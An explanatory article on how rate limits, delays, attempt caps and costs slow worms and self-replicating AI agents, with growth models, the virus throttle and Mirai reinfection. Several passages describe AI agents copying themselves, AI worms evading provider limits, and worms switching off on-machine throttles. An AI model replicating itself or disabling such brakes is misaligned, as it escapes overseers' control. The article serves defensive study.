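# Rate limits, delays and costs as brakes on self-replicating software and AI agents

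## How copies multiply, and what a limit, a delay or a cost changes

Self-replicating software sets up working copies of itself on other computers. The classic form is the computer worm, which copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), used "virus" only for programs that need somebody to open a message or a file first. An AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools so that it can run commands and pursue a task over many steps, can now copy itself too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which publicly available models did so, and describes two ways it could happen outside a laboratory. A person might release such an agent on purpose as an AI worm, which uses a language model to decide how to spread. Or an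 agent might start copying itself on its own initiative, which according to the paper faces more obstacles, partly because current systems may have no lasting motive to do it.

All of these programs grow as populations do, by copies making copies. Their growth depends on how quickly and how often one copy can make another, and on the resources each copy requires. Engineers have tried to limit all three. A rate limit caps how many actions a machine or user may take in a given time. An imposed delay makes every new copy wait before it can act. Economic friction requires money, computation or scarce credentials for each attempt or each copy. A restart cap limits how many times, or how often, a stopped program may start again. These measures sometimes stop the growth, but more often they only slow it enough to give people time, and none of them repairs the flaw that lets a worm in. Balthrop and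 colleagues saw rate limits as useful against any attack that moves faster than the people responding to it.

That arithmetic matters at two stages of an outbreak, first spread and regeneration. During first spread, there are few copies and many vulnerable machines, and few defenders know about the outbreak. Regeneration happens after a clean-up, when the population regrows from copies that defenders missed, or when machines that they cleaned but did not repair are reinfected.

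### The growth model

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a copy of an AI system only once it is running and can help add further systems. Moving a program, restarting it, or copying a model's files to a disk does not by itself add to the population.

Suppose each working copy makes b new copies an hour, while defenders, reboots and failures together eliminate a share d of all copies each hour, called the removal rate. The population then grows at the rate b − d, so after t hours it is e^((b − d)t) times its starting size, and it doubles every ln 2/(b − d) hours, where ln 2 is about 0.69. A copy survives 1/d hours on average, so it makes an average of b/d working copies over its life. This average is called the reproduction number.

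The population grows when b is larger than d, or equivalently when b/d is larger than one. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call the reproduction number the strength of an epidemic and the growth rate its speed, and show that the two always give the same result for whether an outbreak can spread. They argue that epidemiologists rely too heavily on strength. This criticism also applies to brakes on software, because many brakes greatly change speed without changing strength.

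If a worm has b = 1 and d = 0.1 per hour, each copy makes one more every hour and lasts ten hours on average. A rate limit directly reduces b.

| Copying speed | New copies per copy per hour (b) | Reproduction number (b/d) | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1 | 10 | doubles every 0.77 hours |
| One half | 0.5 | 5 | doubles every 1.7 hours |
| One fifth | 0.2 | 2 | doubles every 6.9 hours |
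| One tenth | 0.1 | 1 | stops growing |
| One twentieth | 0.05 | 0.5 | halves every 14 hours |

Slowing the copying fivefold makes the doubling time nine times as long, because copies are still removed at the same rate. Slowing it tenfold ends the growth. Both results depend on the removal rate, d. With no removal, a tenfold slowdown only makes the spread take ten times as long. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) derives this for worms that pick addresses at random, showing that the time to infect a given share of vulnerable machines is inversely proportional to how fast each infected machine scans. Jamil and Chen say in *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics* (2006) that rate control doesn't remove infections itself, but allows time for the antivirus signatures and patches that do.

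The exponential formula holds only while targets are plentiful. As they run out, growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* (Shakkottai and Srikant, 2006) shows that the time to reach a large share of N machines is about ln N divided by the infection rate. For 360,000 machines and 1.8 infections an hour, that is roughly seven hours. Because this time grows with the logarithm of N, a network ten times larger gives defenders only about another hour and a quarter. A worm ten times slower gives them about seventy hours in total.

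### Making copies wait

A fixed delay makes each copy start work later but does not change how many new copies it makes, so the reproduction number stays the same. Champredon and Dushoff (2015) explain in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* that this number is the number of new cases per case and contains no information about how soon they occur. The generation interval, which is the time from one infection to the next infection it causes, measures that timing.

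When every generation takes the same time T, the reproduction number R and the growth rate r are related by R = e^(rT), which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026) applies to mosquito-borne disease. Rearranging gives r = ln(R)/T, so doubling T halves the growth rate. If R is above one, the growth rate stays above zero however large T is.

The effect of a delay depends heavily on what happens during the wait. Suppose first that every new copy of the worm from the table must sit idle for 24 hours, and that nobody can find or remove it during that time. It still makes ten copies once it wakes. The growth rate r now solves b·e^(−rT) = r + d, which gives a doubling time of about 9.5 hours instead of 0.77. The worm spreads much more slowly, but it still takes over everything in the end.

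If defenders remove idle copies at the same 10% an hour as active ones, only e^(−2.4) of them, about 9%, survive the day's wait. The average copy then produces 0.91 successors, and the population shrinks. The break-even wait is ln R/d, here 23 hours. Dushoff and Park treat the general case, in which a constant hazard of removal multiplies transmission at each later time by the chance of having escaped removal until then. An outbreak ends when that hazard is at least as large as its original growth rate. How well a delay works therefore depends on how well people or scanners search for copies while it runs.

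A delay also slows growth more when it is the same for every copy. *Transmissibility of COVID-19 in 11 major cities in China* uses the formula R = (1 + rT₁)(1 + rT₂) for a disease with an average latent period T₁ and an average infectious period T₂. The standard model behind it assumes that both periods vary randomly from case to case. With a latent period that averages 24 hours and R still at ten, the doubling time is only about 5 hours, compared with 9.5 hours when every wait is exactly 24 hours. The copies that happen to get short waits multiply sooner and account for most of the growth. A delay that has exceptions, or that some users shorten, therefore slows growth less than its average length suggests.

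*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) follows an attack that spreads between AI agents through the artifacts they share. Each agent infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the underlying model, and the median generation interval was ten time steps for every model. The paper attributes that interval mainly to how often the schedule gave agents a turn. If every generation took ten steps, the infected population would double in about 26 steps at the lowest infection rate and 9 at the highest. A schedule with half as many turns would roughly double those times, but on this arithmetic alone the attack would still spread.

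Crawley and Tanaka write the growth rate of a population of AI agents as (κq − μ)/τ, where τ is the length of one attempt to add agents, q its chance of success, κ the number added per agent on success, and μ the share of agents lost during one attempt. The population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. Increasing τ alone slows growth but can't turn it into decline. If losses depend on elapsed time, however, a longer attempt also increases μ, which can turn growth into decline.

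### Capping the number of attempts

A cap on attempts directly limits strength, the average number of working copies each copy makes. If each copy gets k attempts in its lifetime, and each attempt has probability p of producing a working copy, that average is kp. If every copy independently follows the same odds, the family tree is a Galton–Watson process. The line is then certain to die out when kp is at most one, except in the trivial case where every copy makes exactly one. When kp is above one, the line has some chance of growing without end.

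How well a cap on attempts limits growth depends on p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. With p = 0.2 and a cap of three attempts, each copy makes an average of 0.6 new copies, and a line with one founder averages 2.5 copies in total, including the founder, before it dies out. With p = 0.8 and the same cap, each copy makes an average of 2.4 new copies, and the tenth generation averages more than 6,000. The largest safe cap is five attempts at p = 0.2 and one attempt at p = 0.8.

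Near the threshold, chance affects whether a line survives. At p = 0.2 and a cap of six, kp is 1.2, yet a line with one founder still dies out about 63% of the time because its early members fail. With ten founders, all the lines die out only about 1% of the time. A loose cap may therefore stop a first release by chance but fail to prevent regrowth from a few dozen survivors.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (2005), applied this reasoning to worms that scan random internet addresses. In their case, p is the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines, and the cap is the number of distinct addresses a machine may contact over weeks or a month. They found that whether the worm can spread depends on the total number of scans, not the scanning rate. For Code Red, a 2001 worm with about 360,000 vulnerable machines, the critical cap is 11,930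 addresses. For Slammer, with 120,000, it is 35,791. A worm that scans slowly to stay under a rate limit still reaches the cap, but takes longer to do so.

If a worm starts on I₀ machines and is certain to die out, the expected total number of infected machines is I₀/(1 − kp), where k is the number of distinct addresses each machine may contact and p is the chance that an address belongs to a vulnerable machine. With ten initial Code Red infections and a budget of 10,000 addresses, that is about 58 machines, and the total stays below 360 with probability 0.99. Halving the budget to 5,000 keeps the total to 27 or fewer with probability 0.95. Either limit would hardly affect ordinary users. In a 30-day record of 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 distinct addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

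This result depends on two conditions. First, a machine that reaches its budget must go offline for a thorough check before its counter returns to zero, so the cap includes a removal step. Without that check, the cap is only a slow rate limit. Second, p must stay small. Sellke and colleagues assumed uniformly random scanning and left worms that choose likelier targets for later work. Under the 10,000-address budget, each copy of a worm ten times better at picking targets would make more than eight new copies. Any cap is therefore weaker against an AI worm, whose whole advantage is a higher chance of success per attempt.

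### Charging for copies

Suppose a copy has to cover its own costs. It earns v an hour, spends c an hour to keep running, and must pay C to set up a new copy. It saves v − c an hour and can afford a new copy after C/(v − c) hours, so the population grows at the rate (v − c)/C.

Say a copy earns €1.50 an hour, costs €1.00 an hour to run, and pays €50 for each successor. It needs 100 hours to save up, and the population doubles about every 69 hours. Raising the entry price to €100 pushes that to 139 hours, but growth goes on, because a profitable copy can always save a little longer. Raising the running cost to €1.60 makes every copy lose money, and the population shrinks as reserves run out. (How quickly depends on those reserves and on when leases end; below zero the formula gives the direction and not the pace.)

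If copies are removed at a rate d, net growth is (v − c)/C − d. The entry price C can then stop growth if it is high enough that the average copy disappears before earning back its cost. In the example, a price of €50 is enough if copies last less than 100 hours on average. C also rises as more attempts fail. If each attempt costs €5 and one in five succeeds, a new copy costs €25 in attempts alone.

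Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an AI agent that funds itself breaks even when its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They say it can copy itself once its capital exceeds a "replication budget", and that its lineage persists if new copies start faster than others can take them down.

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, tested working software on replicas of a payment network and a server market. The software rents servers to distribute media files and uses any surplus to rent more. With a lump sum of €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it held between 40 and 80 live servers for 510 days, through 268 births and 190 deaths. An early rise in numbers is therefore poor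 evidence that a population can support itself, because a starting fund can pay for months of growth even when the population earns nothing and will eventually collapse. The researchers also let the reserve that each server keeps before reproducing vary from parent to child. Lineages with small reserves multiplied faster when income was high, but those with large reserves did not show the expected advantage when income paused.

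All of this assumes that each copy has to be paid for. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI worm that runs on hijacked computers, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing. With c and C both near zero, prices can't slow the worm's spread.

### What slowness is worth after a clean-up

If defenders remove 99% of all copies and then stop, the survivors must grow a hundredfold to restore the old population, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. That takes less than seven hours if the population doubles every hour, and about 20 days if it doubles every three days. In the worked example, the unrestricted worm recovers in about 5 hours, and the worm slowed to one fifth of that speed recovers in about 46 hours.

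More thorough clean-ups gain surprisingly little time compared with slower copying. Going from 99% to 99.9% removal means finding nine out of every ten copies that a 99% sweep would miss, and it delays the population's recovery by only 3.3 doublings. Halving the copying rate doubles the time every doubling takes, and more than doubles it once removal is taken into account. It also changes what kind of organisation can keep up. Holding the population down by clean-ups alone takes a 99% sweep every 6.6 doublings. A staffed security team can manage that if copies double about every three days, which requires a sweep every 20 days, but nobody can do it by hand if they double about every hour, which requires one every seven hours.

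A machine that defenders clean without repairing can be infected again. In the standard model of this cycle, the infection settles at a steady share of all vulnerable machines, equal to 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. The unrestricted worm in the example, with R = 10, would hold 90% of them indefinitely. At one fifth of the speed, R is 2 and it would hold half. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses this model to project an attack that spreads between AI agents and gets an R of 21 to 32, which implies a steady infected share of 95% or more. Those figures rest on assumptions, including five active contacts per agent and a 5% chance in each cycle that somebody resets an infected one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured a much lower R of 1.3 to 2.1 for a different attack, and the measured numbers deserve more weight as a guide to how fast such attacks spread in practice.

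In everything above, a copy's capability does not depend on how many other copies exist. Crawley and Tanaka consider agents that pool their discoveries, so that larger groups succeed more often. There may then be a critical population size below which a group shrinks and above which it grows. In one illustration, a population of 16 shrinks while any population above about 463 grows, even though the agents are identical. This would make clean-ups more useful, because a sweep that pushed the population below the threshold would cause it to die out even if some copies were missed. It would also make tests on small groups falsely reassuring. The theory is deliberately simple, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim to know whether any existing population of agents is near such a threshold.

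### Where someone can enforce a brake

A limit, a delay or a price can be applied on the machine that runs the copy or in the network. Software on the machine has the most detail about what each program is doing, but Jamil and Chen point out that infection can compromise it and that most machines have no central manager who could install it across them. In the network, a single access router can limit many machines at once and sits outside all of them. It can also slow traffic in both directions. In Jamil and Chen's calculations, this worked much better than slowing outbound traffic alone, because it also protects the machines behind the router from unrestricted infected machines elsewhere.

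The remaining option is a service that the copy needs, such as a seller of server time, a shop for software packages, an email provider, or the provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and is used over the internet. The service can count, charge for, delay or refuse requests, and the copy has no access to the counter. These controls don't affect a copy that can do without the service. Guan and colleagues' worm uses open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, so it never sends a request that a model provider could limit.

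The share of machines a brake covers matters wherever the brake is applied. If a limit completely stops outgoing copies on half of all machines and the other half have no limit, the example worm still doubles every 1.7 hours, because half of its new infections land on machines that can pass it on. Growth stops only once the limit covers 90% of machines.

A brake that the copy can switch off gives even less protection. A worm with administrator rights on a machine can delete a limiter that runs there as an ordinary program, which returns b to its unrestricted value. Even one such copy can be enough to defeat the limit. Suppose a thousand copies obey a fivefold slowdown and one has disabled it. The thousand grow at 0.1 an hour and the one at 0.9, so its descendants outnumber all the others in under nine hours. After that, the outbreak doubles nearly as fast as it would with no limit.

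## Limits on new network connections: the virus throttle

Code Red and Slammer spread by scanning. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever it found there. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers that Code Red infected in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute, according to CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement centre in San Diego. Slammer followed on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of machines it had infected doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red.

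Growing from one copy to 359,000 takes about 18 doublings, or roughly 11 hours at Code Red's pace. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, which takes about 16 doublings, or little more than two minutes at 8.5 seconds each.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, and the worm was unusually easy to block because it used a network port that few important services needed. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the filters did nothing to limit its spread, because the earliest ones came long after it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. An hour's delay is long enough for more than 400 doublings of Slammer, compared with fewer than two of Code Red.

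Slammer spread so fast because it didn't wait for replies. Code Red opened an ordinary connection to each address, so every attempt had to wait for an answer or a time-out, and an infected machine could make only a limited number of attempts at once. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which a machine could send without first checking that anything would receive it. Its main limit was bandwidth, the capacity of the network lines. A 100-megabit line can carry about 30,000 such packets a second. Moore and colleagues observed up to 26,000 a second from one machine and estimated an average of 4,000 early in the outbreak. After about three minutes, the infected machines together were sending more than 55 million a second, and growth slowed because they were competing for the same overloaded lines. The congestion that slowed the worm also disrupted flights and cash machines. Moore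 and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to work automatically.

### How the throttle works

Matthew Williamson invented the virus throttle at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), he pointed out that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes new contacts slowly and often returns to machines it contacted recently. A limit that applies only to new contacts can therefore slow a worm a great deal while hardly affecting the user.

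Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a version for Linux that works as follows:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer contacted recently, called the working set.
2. When a program tries to open a connection, the throttle looks for the destination on the list. If the destination is there, the connection goes ahead at once. It also goes ahead if the list has a free place, and the new machine takes that place.
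3. Every other request joins a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, together with any others for the same machine. That machine replaces the oldest entry on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the oldest entry drops out and leaves a place for the next new machine.
5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

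The computer can thus make any number of connections to the five machines on its list, but it can add only about one new machine a second. The throttle works without identifying the worm, so it can act on one nobody has seen before. Because it delays requests instead of discarding them, mistakenly throttling a legitimate program usually delays the user by a second or two.

The design combines two of the brakes from the growth model. It limits the rate of requests by releasing one a second, and it caps attempts by blocking everything once 100 requests are waiting. The cap matters more once a worm triggers it, because the infected machine then can't spread the worm until somebody restores its connections.

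### Stopping times and effects on users

Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle on an isolated network against the real worm Nimda and a harmless test worm that could scan at different speeds. They also tested a version for single-packet traffic against Slammer. They and two colleagues published results for slower test worms in Virus Bulletin (2003), a trade magazine about computer viruses.

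| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106 seconds | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.2 seconds | 11 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

(Estimates of Nimda's speed range from 120 to 400 attempts a second, even among papers by the same researchers.)

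A worm that tries to contact r new machines a second adds r − 1 requests to the queue every second, so it reaches the cut-off after about 100/(r − 1) seconds. That gives 100 seconds at two attempts a second and 25 seconds at five, both close to the measured times. The fastest worms hit the cut-off sooner than the formula predicts.

Even the slowest worm in the table can try only a few addresses before the throttle blocks it. About one in 11,930 random addresses belonged to a machine that Code Red could infect, and Sellke and colleagues' cap is based on this figure. A copy that makes 104 connections before the throttle blocks it would therefore infect 0.009 other machines on average. If every machine had a throttle, such a worm would die out almost immediately, as long as people cleaned the blocked machines before reconnecting them.

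The throttle had little effect on normal use. In a two-month trial with three users, 97.8% of more than 80,000 connections went through without delay and another 1.7% waited one second. The longest delay, five seconds, occurred once, and the users said they hadn't noticed any delays. Three people are a small sample, but Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic from a range of machines on HP's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle. In their preliminary results, the simulator never flagged legitimate traffic as a worm.

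Some computers normally contact many different machines at high speed. Virus Bulletin's article lists web crawlers, network scanners, notification services and the servers that translate internet names into addresses. Two Microsoft networking protocols, one for finding computers by name and one for file sharing, also produced bursts of traffic to many machines. The researchers accepted that these machines and protocols would be hard to throttle, and that a worm using them could spread unhindered. The right settings also depend on a computer's normal traffic. Remembering five machines and allowing one new one a second suited web browsing on office computers in 2003, but software that routinely contacts dozens of new servers at once would need a looser limit.

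### Why the shape of the network doesn't matter

Balthrop, Williamson and colleagues compared throttling with vaccination, which here means protecting selected machines completely. In some networks a few machines have far more links than the rest, and protecting those few can stop an epidemic. The researchers studied four real networks and found that this would not work well in any of them. In a network of email address books, defenders would have to protect the best-connected 10% of users, and in a network of people who had recently exchanged email, about 87%. On the internet, almost any machine can contact any other, so there is no small group of highly connected machines to protect.

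Worm authors can also change the network over which a worm spreads. Nimda found web servers by trying random addresses. If it had followed links between web pages, it would have spread over a network with a completely different shape, and a vaccination plan designed for the original network might have failed. A throttle works without a map of the network because it limits how fast each machine makes new contacts, regardless of which machines it contacts. But normal traffic must look clearly different from a worm's for the throttle to work.

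Even if every machine has a throttle, it only slows an epidemic. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that limiting Nimda to one new machine a second, down from 400, would lengthen its spread from a day to over a year. By the same reasoning, limiting Slammer to one attempt a second, down from an average of 4,000, would lengthen its doubling time from 8.5 seconds to more than nine hours, so its 16 doublings would take about six days. That is enough time to install an existing patch, which was available for Slammer, but unpatched machines would still end up infected.

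These calculations count only the slower release of connections, not the cut-off, so they understate the effect of a complete throttle. They also assume that every machine has a throttle, which turned out to be the bigger problem.

### When only some machines have a throttle

Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 machines and varied how many had throttles. With none, the worm infected all 16 in about 20 minutes. With throttles on a quarter or half of the machines, it spread just as fast. With throttles on three quarters, it infected only about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them, it didn't spread. The two published accounts differ on how the 75% test ended. In Virus Bulletin's account, the worm reached every machine in about an hour, but Twycross and Williamson write that it hadn't done so after more than 70 minutes.

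The test was harsh, because Nimda mainly targets nearby addresses and a single unthrottled machine can attack every other machine on such a small network. The throttles did reduce congestion at every level of coverage. Worm traffic fell by about 25% when a quarter of the machines had throttles, and by about 90% when three quarters did.

On a large network, partial coverage has a more regular effect. The worm keeps growing through the machines without a throttle, as in the earlier example of a limit on half of all machines. If a share q of vulnerable machines has a throttle that cuts their rate of infecting others to a fraction s of what it was, early growth falls to 1 − q + sq of its former rate, ignoring removals. This is about 1 − q when s is close to zero. Jamil and Chen's equations lead to the same result.

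| Share of machines with a throttle | Growth rate | Slammer doubles every | Code Red doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.5 seconds | 37 minutes |
| 50% | 50% | 17 seconds | 74 minutes |
| 75% | 25% | 34 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 10% | 85 seconds | 6 hours |
| 99% | 1% | 14 minutes | 62 hours |

A stricter throttle can't make up for missing coverage. If half of the machines have a throttle that slows them 400-fold, the worm still grows at 50.1% of its original rate, and a throttle that blocks those machines completely only reduces this to 50%. Even with throttles on 99% of machines, Slammer would have infected most vulnerable machines in under four hours.

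Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, reached the same figures, a twofold slowdown at half coverage and a tenfold one at 90%, and considered them a fundamental weakness. They also pointed out that owners have little incentive to install a throttle, because it protects other people's machines but leaves their own just as likely to catch the worm. They therefore recommended combining filters against incoming attacks with measures that make software harder to exploit, since both give the owner some of the benefit.

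Halving the growth rate can still greatly reduce a worm's spread, because growth is exponential. By the time an unrestricted worm has spread from one machine to 10,000, the same worm at half the growth rate has reached about 100. Whether this helps depends on what defenders do with the extra time. In a model that combined throttles with signature-based clean-up, the HP researchers found that outbreaks did much less damage once 50–60% of machines had throttles.

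Shakkottai and Srikant show that slowing a worm can sharply reduce the number of machines infected at once if machines pass the patch on to each other. The result depends on γ, the ratio of the patch's speed to the worm's. When γ is above one, the largest number infected at any time is on the order of N^(1/γ), where N is the number of vulnerable machines. When the patch and the worm spread equally fast, the worm can reach a large share of the population. Halving the worm's speed raises γ to two, and for a worm like Code Red the peak drops to the order of 1,000 machines out of 360,000. If a fixed set of servers hands out the patch, however, the same slowdown makes almost no difference. The servers can't keep up with exponential growth at either speed, and the worm reaches about 200,000 machines within seven hours.

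Network operators could avoid the incentive problem by limiting traffic for their customers. Jamil and Chen summarise a comparison by Wong and colleagues of rate limits on individual computers, on the access routers that connect local networks, and on backbone routers, which carry traffic between networks. Limits on computers and access routers slowed the spread only in proportion to the number of devices that had them. Limits on backbone routers were the most effective. Jamil and Chen caution that the analysis was approximate and assumed that all traffic passes through a single central hub, which is not how the internet is built.

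### Counting failed connections

An operator whose router carries traffic from thousands of machines can look for infected ones by counting each machine's failed connections. Most random addresses have no web server behind them, and in one experiment only 0.4% of connections to random addresses on the standard web port succeeded. Ordinary users mostly contact servers that exist, so a machine with many failed connections is probably scanning, and its failure rate is close to its scanning rate.

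An internet provider can limit only the machines whose failed connections exceed a threshold. Healthy machines can then make successful connections as fast as they like, which Williamson's throttle doesn't allow. The provider can also do this without persuading millions of owners to install anything. Versions of the method tolerate a short burst of failures from one machine if its long-term average stays low, or a few machines with high failure rates if the average across the network is low.

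The method depends on an accurate count of failed connections, which can be hard to get. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* points out that the original design counted the error messages returned after failed attempts. Many organisations now block those messages because attackers use them to explore networks, so a scanning machine may appear to have very few failures. A healthy computer can also produce a long series of failures if its email program retries every minute while a mail server is down.

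The paper's solution is to compare connection requests with the replies that accept them, and to count each destination only once. Storing every pair of addresses would take too much of a router's fast memory. One university's main gateway handled more than ten million distinct pairs a day, which would take over 320 million bits to store. The paper uses two compact tables of bits that all machines share, one for requests and one for replies. A repeated request to the same destination sets the same bit again, so it adds nothing to the count. The operator can estimate each machine's failure rate from the number of bits still at zero.

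Limits can also be based on name lookups. People and ordinary programs usually start from a name, such as a website's, which the computer translates into a numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). A worm that makes up random addresses skips this step. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several kinds of limits on real traffic and recorded attacks from a sizeable network. Limits based on DNS had substantially lower error rates than those based on other traffic statistics. This suggests that many false alarms came from the signal the limits relied on, since the number of new contacts alone can't distinguish a worm from a busy legitimate program.

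Both signals are weak against a worm that starts with a list of known vulnerable machines, which Brumley and colleagues call a hit-list worm. Such a worm has few failed connections, and if its list contains names, it can look them up like any other program.

### The limit in Windows XP

Microsoft built a related limit into Windows XP Service Pack 2, an update released in August 2004. It allowed each computer ten half-open outgoing connections at a time. A connection is half-open while the computer waits for the other machine's first reply. Windows queued further attempts and recorded the event in its system log. The limit was meant to slow worms that scan random addresses, since most of their requests get no answer and each unanswered request occupies one of the ten places until it times out. If that takes 20 seconds, the worm can make about one attempt every two seconds. Connections to machines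 that reply promptly free their places almost at once.

Unlike Williamson's throttle, the Windows limit had no cut-off, so a worm could keep scanning at the lower speed for as long as the machine stayed infected. The limit would not have applied to a worm like Slammer, because it sent single packets and never opened a connection.

Users of file-sharing programs complained most. These programs try to connect to many other people's computers at once, many of which are switched off, so they behaved much like a scanning worm. People who scanned networks for work also hit the limit. Users soon circulated small tools that raised the limit by altering the Windows network driver. A worm with enough control over the machine could make the same change, and Conficker, which appeared in 2008, did so. Microsoft dropped the limit by default in 2009, in Windows 7 and the second service pack for Windows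 Vista.

The HP researchers had foreseen this kind of tampering, because recent worms such as Bugbear had begun switching off firewalls and antivirus software. They proposed either hiding the throttle on the machine, which can only delay an attacker who has a copy to study, or moving it into the network.

### Slow worms and email worms

A worm that tries one new address a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle neither delays it nor raises an alarm. At that rate, Slammer would have lost nearly all of its advantage, but Code Red would have lost much less. Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes implies that each infected machine effectively tried only about four addresses a second. At one a second, it would have doubled every 2.3 hours and completed its 18 doublings in a little under two days instead of 11 hours.

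Each copy would still try 86,400 addresses a day and infect about seven machines. To stop the outbreak, defenders would have to remove copies within 3.3 hours on average. The HP researchers accepted that slow worms would get through and argued that other defences could deal with them. That is reasonable if a signature or patch reaches most machines within a day or so, but the throttle gives no warning that a slow worm has started spreading.

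A worm ten times as likely to pick a vulnerable address would spread faster than the unrestricted Code Red, even within the throttle's limit. At one attempt a second, the number of infected machines would double every 14 minutes. The throttle also doesn't limit repeated connections to machines in the working set. A password-guessing botnet, a network of hijacked devices that break into others by trying common passwords, could therefore make unlimited guesses against those machines.

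Email worms can also escape the throttle, because a computer normally sends all its mail through the same server, which stays on the list of recent contacts. A worm that uses this server can send hundreds of infected messages without connecting to a new machine. Infected computers send messages faster and to more different addresses than people do, so Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* applies the limit to recipients instead of machines. The settings suggested in Virus Bulletin were to remember about 20 addresses and allow one new address every ten minutes.

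That limit is far stricter than one new machine a second, but an email is also far more likely to succeed than a scan of a random address. If one recipient in fifty opened the attachment, a worm that stayed within the limit could send 144 messages a day and still infect almost three people a day. An email worm would eventually run out of addresses, whereas a scanning worm can continue for as long as the machine is on. The HP researchers expected partial coverage to work better against email worms than it had against Nimda, because this would limit the damage each unprotected machine could do. The outgoing mail server is also a natural place to enforce the limit outside the user's computer.

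## Reinfection after a clean-up: Mirai and later device botnets

Mirai was a password-guessing botnet that ran mainly on home routers, security cameras and video recorders. Its operators used the devices to flood websites and other services with traffic. Owners could remove Mirai by restarting a device, but the device was then as easy to infect as before, so the botnet held more than 200,000 devices for weeks.

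Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked Mirai from its first scan on 1 August 2016 to the end of February 2017 by recording its probes of 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. Mirai infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes, probably because the attackers had already scanned for two hours before the release, and 64,500 within 20 hours. Early on, the number of infected devices doubled about every 76 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. Growth must have slowed well before the first day was over, because doubling every 76 minutes would have taken the total from 11,000 to 64,500 in little more than three hours. In September the number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

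Each infected device tried random addresses. When another device answered, Mirai tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If the device's login was on the list, each visit had about a 16% chance of guessing it, so a correct guess came on about the sixth visit on average. The infected device then reported the login to a central server, and a separate program run by the operator installed the new copy. Mirai therefore needed its operator's servers for every infection, unlike Code Red. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that this installer, the guessing and the slow hardware may all have limited how fast Mirai spread. Most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes a second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate.

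### Why more frequent reboots barely help

Mirai deleted its own file once it was running, so it existed only in a device's memory. Restarting the device removed it but left the password unchanged. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six became infected again, after average times ranging from under two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage unit.

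The standard reinfection model explains why rebooting does so little here. When a share i of devices is already infected, each infected device makes b(1 − i) new infections an hour. The infected share stops changing when this rate equals d, which is now the number of times an hour that each device reboots. The share therefore settles at 1 − d/b, or 1 − 1/R. Mirai's early doubling time implies that b was about 0.55 an hour. The table compares Mirai with a version that spreads at a tenth of the speed.

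| Average time between reboots | Infected share at Mirai's speed | Infected share at one tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 99% | 89% |
| One day | 92% | 24% |
| Six hours | 70% | dies out |
| Three hours | 39% | dies out |
| 90 minutes | dies out | dies out |

If owners rebooted every device daily instead of weekly, the infected share would fall only from 99% to 92%. Slowing the botnet's spread tenfold while keeping weekly reboots would leave 89% infected. Doing both would reduce the share to 24%, because it depends on the ratio of the reboot rate to the infection rate, and neither measure alone brings the two rates close together. The model assumes that all devices are equally easy to reach and infect, so these percentages are only a guide. In the laboratory, the six reinfected devices stayed clean for 21 minutes on average. An exposed device that was reinfected that quickly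 and rebooted once a day would be clean only about 1.5% of the time.

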